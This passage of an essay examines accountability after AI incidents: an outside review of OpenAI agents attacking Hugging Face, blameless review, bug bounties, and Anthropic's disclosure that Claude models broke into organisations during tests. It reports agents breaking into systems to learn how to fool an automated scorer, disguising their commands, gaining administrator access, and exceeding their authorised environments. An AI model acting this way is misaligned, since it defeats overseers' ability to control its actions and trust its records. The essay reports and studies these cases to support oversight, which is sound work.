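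OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the review except a general description of the review's scope and terms. It limited the reviewers to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased other passages. They also changed some of the emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented. The reviewers stated at the top that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

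METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Wijk and colleagues admitted in a footnote that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outside researchers in future, and that this had affected some of their judgements during drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. Such an admission is unusual, but readers still can't tell which passages were affected. Any reviewer who needs the company's invitation faces the same pressure.

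Most transcripts were too long for a person to read in the time available, so the reviewers had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them. Agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. The model made several errors that the reviewers did not catch for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately.

Even so, the review improved on what OpenAI would have published alone. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the reviewers pointed out gaps, it gave them nearly 1,200 from a broader search, including some they already had. To test whether the collection was complete, the reviewers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection had written well over 95% of the relevant messages.

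The reviewers also reached a different conclusion from OpenAI about why the agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI said the agents were trying to find or steal the solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to generate the answers within hours of setting up the message board. But the agents believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer.

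If the agents were trying to get the answers, OpenAI could hide the answers better. If they were trying to deceive the scorer, the company also has to worry about whether it can trust its records of what agents do. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent disguised a command it was running, though only in small tests.

### Blameless review

OpenAI did not name the staff who advised on June 27 that the test could continue. Omitting names is normal in software engineering, where many companies practise blameless review. The team reconstructs what each person knew at the time and why their decision seemed reasonable, then changes the process so that the next person is less likely to make the same mistake. Aviation has long worked in a similar way, because airlines depend on pilots to report their own errors.

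The engineering case for this is strong. If a company dismisses an engineer for forgetting a step, someone else can still forget the same step. Colleagues also learn to hide their mistakes, including near misses that would have revealed a weakness. And decisions look worse in hindsight. An on-call engineer may see dozens of harmless alerts for every serious one, and a reader who already knows which alert was serious can easily forget the others.

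One of OpenAI's changes shows how a company can correct a bad decision without punishing anyone. When its monitors raise the most severe kind of alert, responders now have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the default in June, when a test kept running unless someone made the case for stopping it.

In a blameless review, investigators treat "human error" as the starting point for further questions. Anthropic's official statement about the Claude Code leak gave human error as the cause and explained no further. Cherny went further and blamed a manual step, but in a full review, reviewers would also have asked why that step was still manual a year after a similar leak.

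One objection to blaming "the process" for a failure is that nobody is then accountable to people outside the company. Customers may reasonably ask who designed the process, who set its budget, and whether those people will face consequences. The engineer who made the mistake may need protection from blame, but blaming the process also protects executives.

But an organisation can be accountable without punishing the person who made the mistake. It can compensate the people it harmed, answer a regulator's questions, pay a fine or lose a contract. Aviation again provides a model. US law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about a crash out of lawsuits for damages, which encourages people to speak openly to investigators, but passengers can still sue the airline.

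This reply works only if somebody outside the company can demand an explanation, as state officials can for the Hugging Face attack. In August the Alabama attorney general's office sent OpenAI a subpoena, according to Axios, and other states asked the company to preserve internal documents. These demands may make staff more careful about what they put in writing, which is a real drawback, but they are still better than leaving the company to judge itself.

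Blameless review is meant for honest mistakes and should not protect someone who hides an incident or knowingly ignores a danger. The executives who decide how much risk to accept should have to explain those decisions, at least to the board. OpenAI says a board committee oversees its safety work, but the company did not publish the committee's conclusions about the June decision.

### Coordinated disclosure and bug bounties

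Outsiders also find problems that a company has missed or would prefer not to discuss. Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately and gives the owner time to fix it, often about 90 days, before publishing it. The deadline gives the owner a reason to hurry, and publication lets other companies learn from the flaw. Hacktron, for example, published its account only after OpenAI had fixed the login flaw.

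Developers do the same when they find flaws in other companies' software. On July 6, OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw in its Artifactory software that OpenAI's agents had used to gain administrator access.

Bug bounties give outsiders a reason to look for security flaws. OpenAI's disclosure policy welcomes reports from "hackers acting in good faith". The company rewarded 209 reports between April 2023 and March 2025, about nine a month, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025). Outsiders therefore regularly find real problems, though the count doesn't measure how serious those problems were.

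In March 2026, OpenAI added a second programme for risks of misuse and harm that do not count as ordinary security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). SecurityWeek reports that the programme pays up to $7,500, at OpenAI's discretion. It is useful because a researcher may get an agent to do something dangerous without breaking into anything.

Bounties provide limited scrutiny, since the company decides which systems to include and how much to pay for a report. The two sides can also disagree about what the rules allow, as Anthropic's dispute with Cathedral showed. The public may never hear about a flaw if the company pays for the report and neither side publishes it. A researcher can discover that a system is open to attack, but not why staff ignored an earlier warning.

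Confidentiality terms can stop even people with a legitimate interest from learning about a flaw, as did the terms Anthropic set for the roughly forty organisations in Project Glasswing. Representative Gottheimer opposed those terms in a letter published by his office, arguing that a large hospital or utility with access to Mythos should be able to warn smaller ones that use similar software.

Anthropic made exceptions to the restrictions for urgent threats, which participants could share with trusted partners and others with a stake in the matter. It did not remove the restrictions altogether, although Gottheimer's office credited it with doing so in the headline of a May announcement. The compromise may well be right, because publicly announcing an unfixed flaw would also help attackers. Gottheimer urged OpenAI to let members of its similar programme share what they find too.

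### Assurances without logs

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during security tests run by Irregular, an outside company. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left the test environment connected to the internet. The earliest break-in was in April. Anthropic began looking for such cases on July 23, two days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI's announcement seems to have prompted the search.

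Casar (2026) and 21 other members of Congress sent Anthropic 17 questions on August 10 and asked it to publish the logs. Anthropic replied on August 24 but did not release them. In a second letter, on September 2, Casar (2026) objected that the company had not fully answered most of the questions, including how often its models had gone beyond their authorised environment in the past year.

Casar's most important objection was that nobody outside Anthropic could evaluate its claim that the safeguards on its public products "would have prevented the behavior identified in these three incidents" while the company withheld the logs. He was right, because an independent engineer would need the logs to test the safeguards against the models' recorded actions and count how many were blocked. OpenAI similarly claimed that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the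 Hugging Face breach. METR and Redwood did not test that claim, because OpenAI's fixes were outside the scope of their review.

Anthropic had also reviewed 141,006 test runs and found only these three incidents. Casar asked which models, tests and dates the runs covered, without which the figure means little. The August letter also questioned Anthropic's view that the incidents were operational failures rather than misbehaviour by the models. Anthropic based this view on the models' written reasoning, which suggested they thought the internet was simulated. The letter cited the company's own research showing that such reasoning often leaves out what drives a model's behaviour, and asked whether Anthropic had tested the explanation in any other way.

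These questions were justified. By September 9, within six weeks of the first announcement, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident and changed its explanation, judging that the models' behaviour was misaligned after all.

Publishing complete logs could reveal working attacks, victims' data and clues about how a company trains its models. OpenAI's arrangement with METR and Redwood is a reasonable compromise, because the reviewers could read unredacted transcripts but could not publish everything in them. Anthropic has also agreed to a review by METR.

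Reviewers can also be hacked. METR disclosed that earlier in 2026 attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Letting reviewers read the logs at the developer's offices, as OpenAI did, reduces this risk. But a company that controls access to the logs can still keep the most awkward questions out of the agreed scope of the review. A regulator or court with the power to demand the logs does not have to accept those terms.
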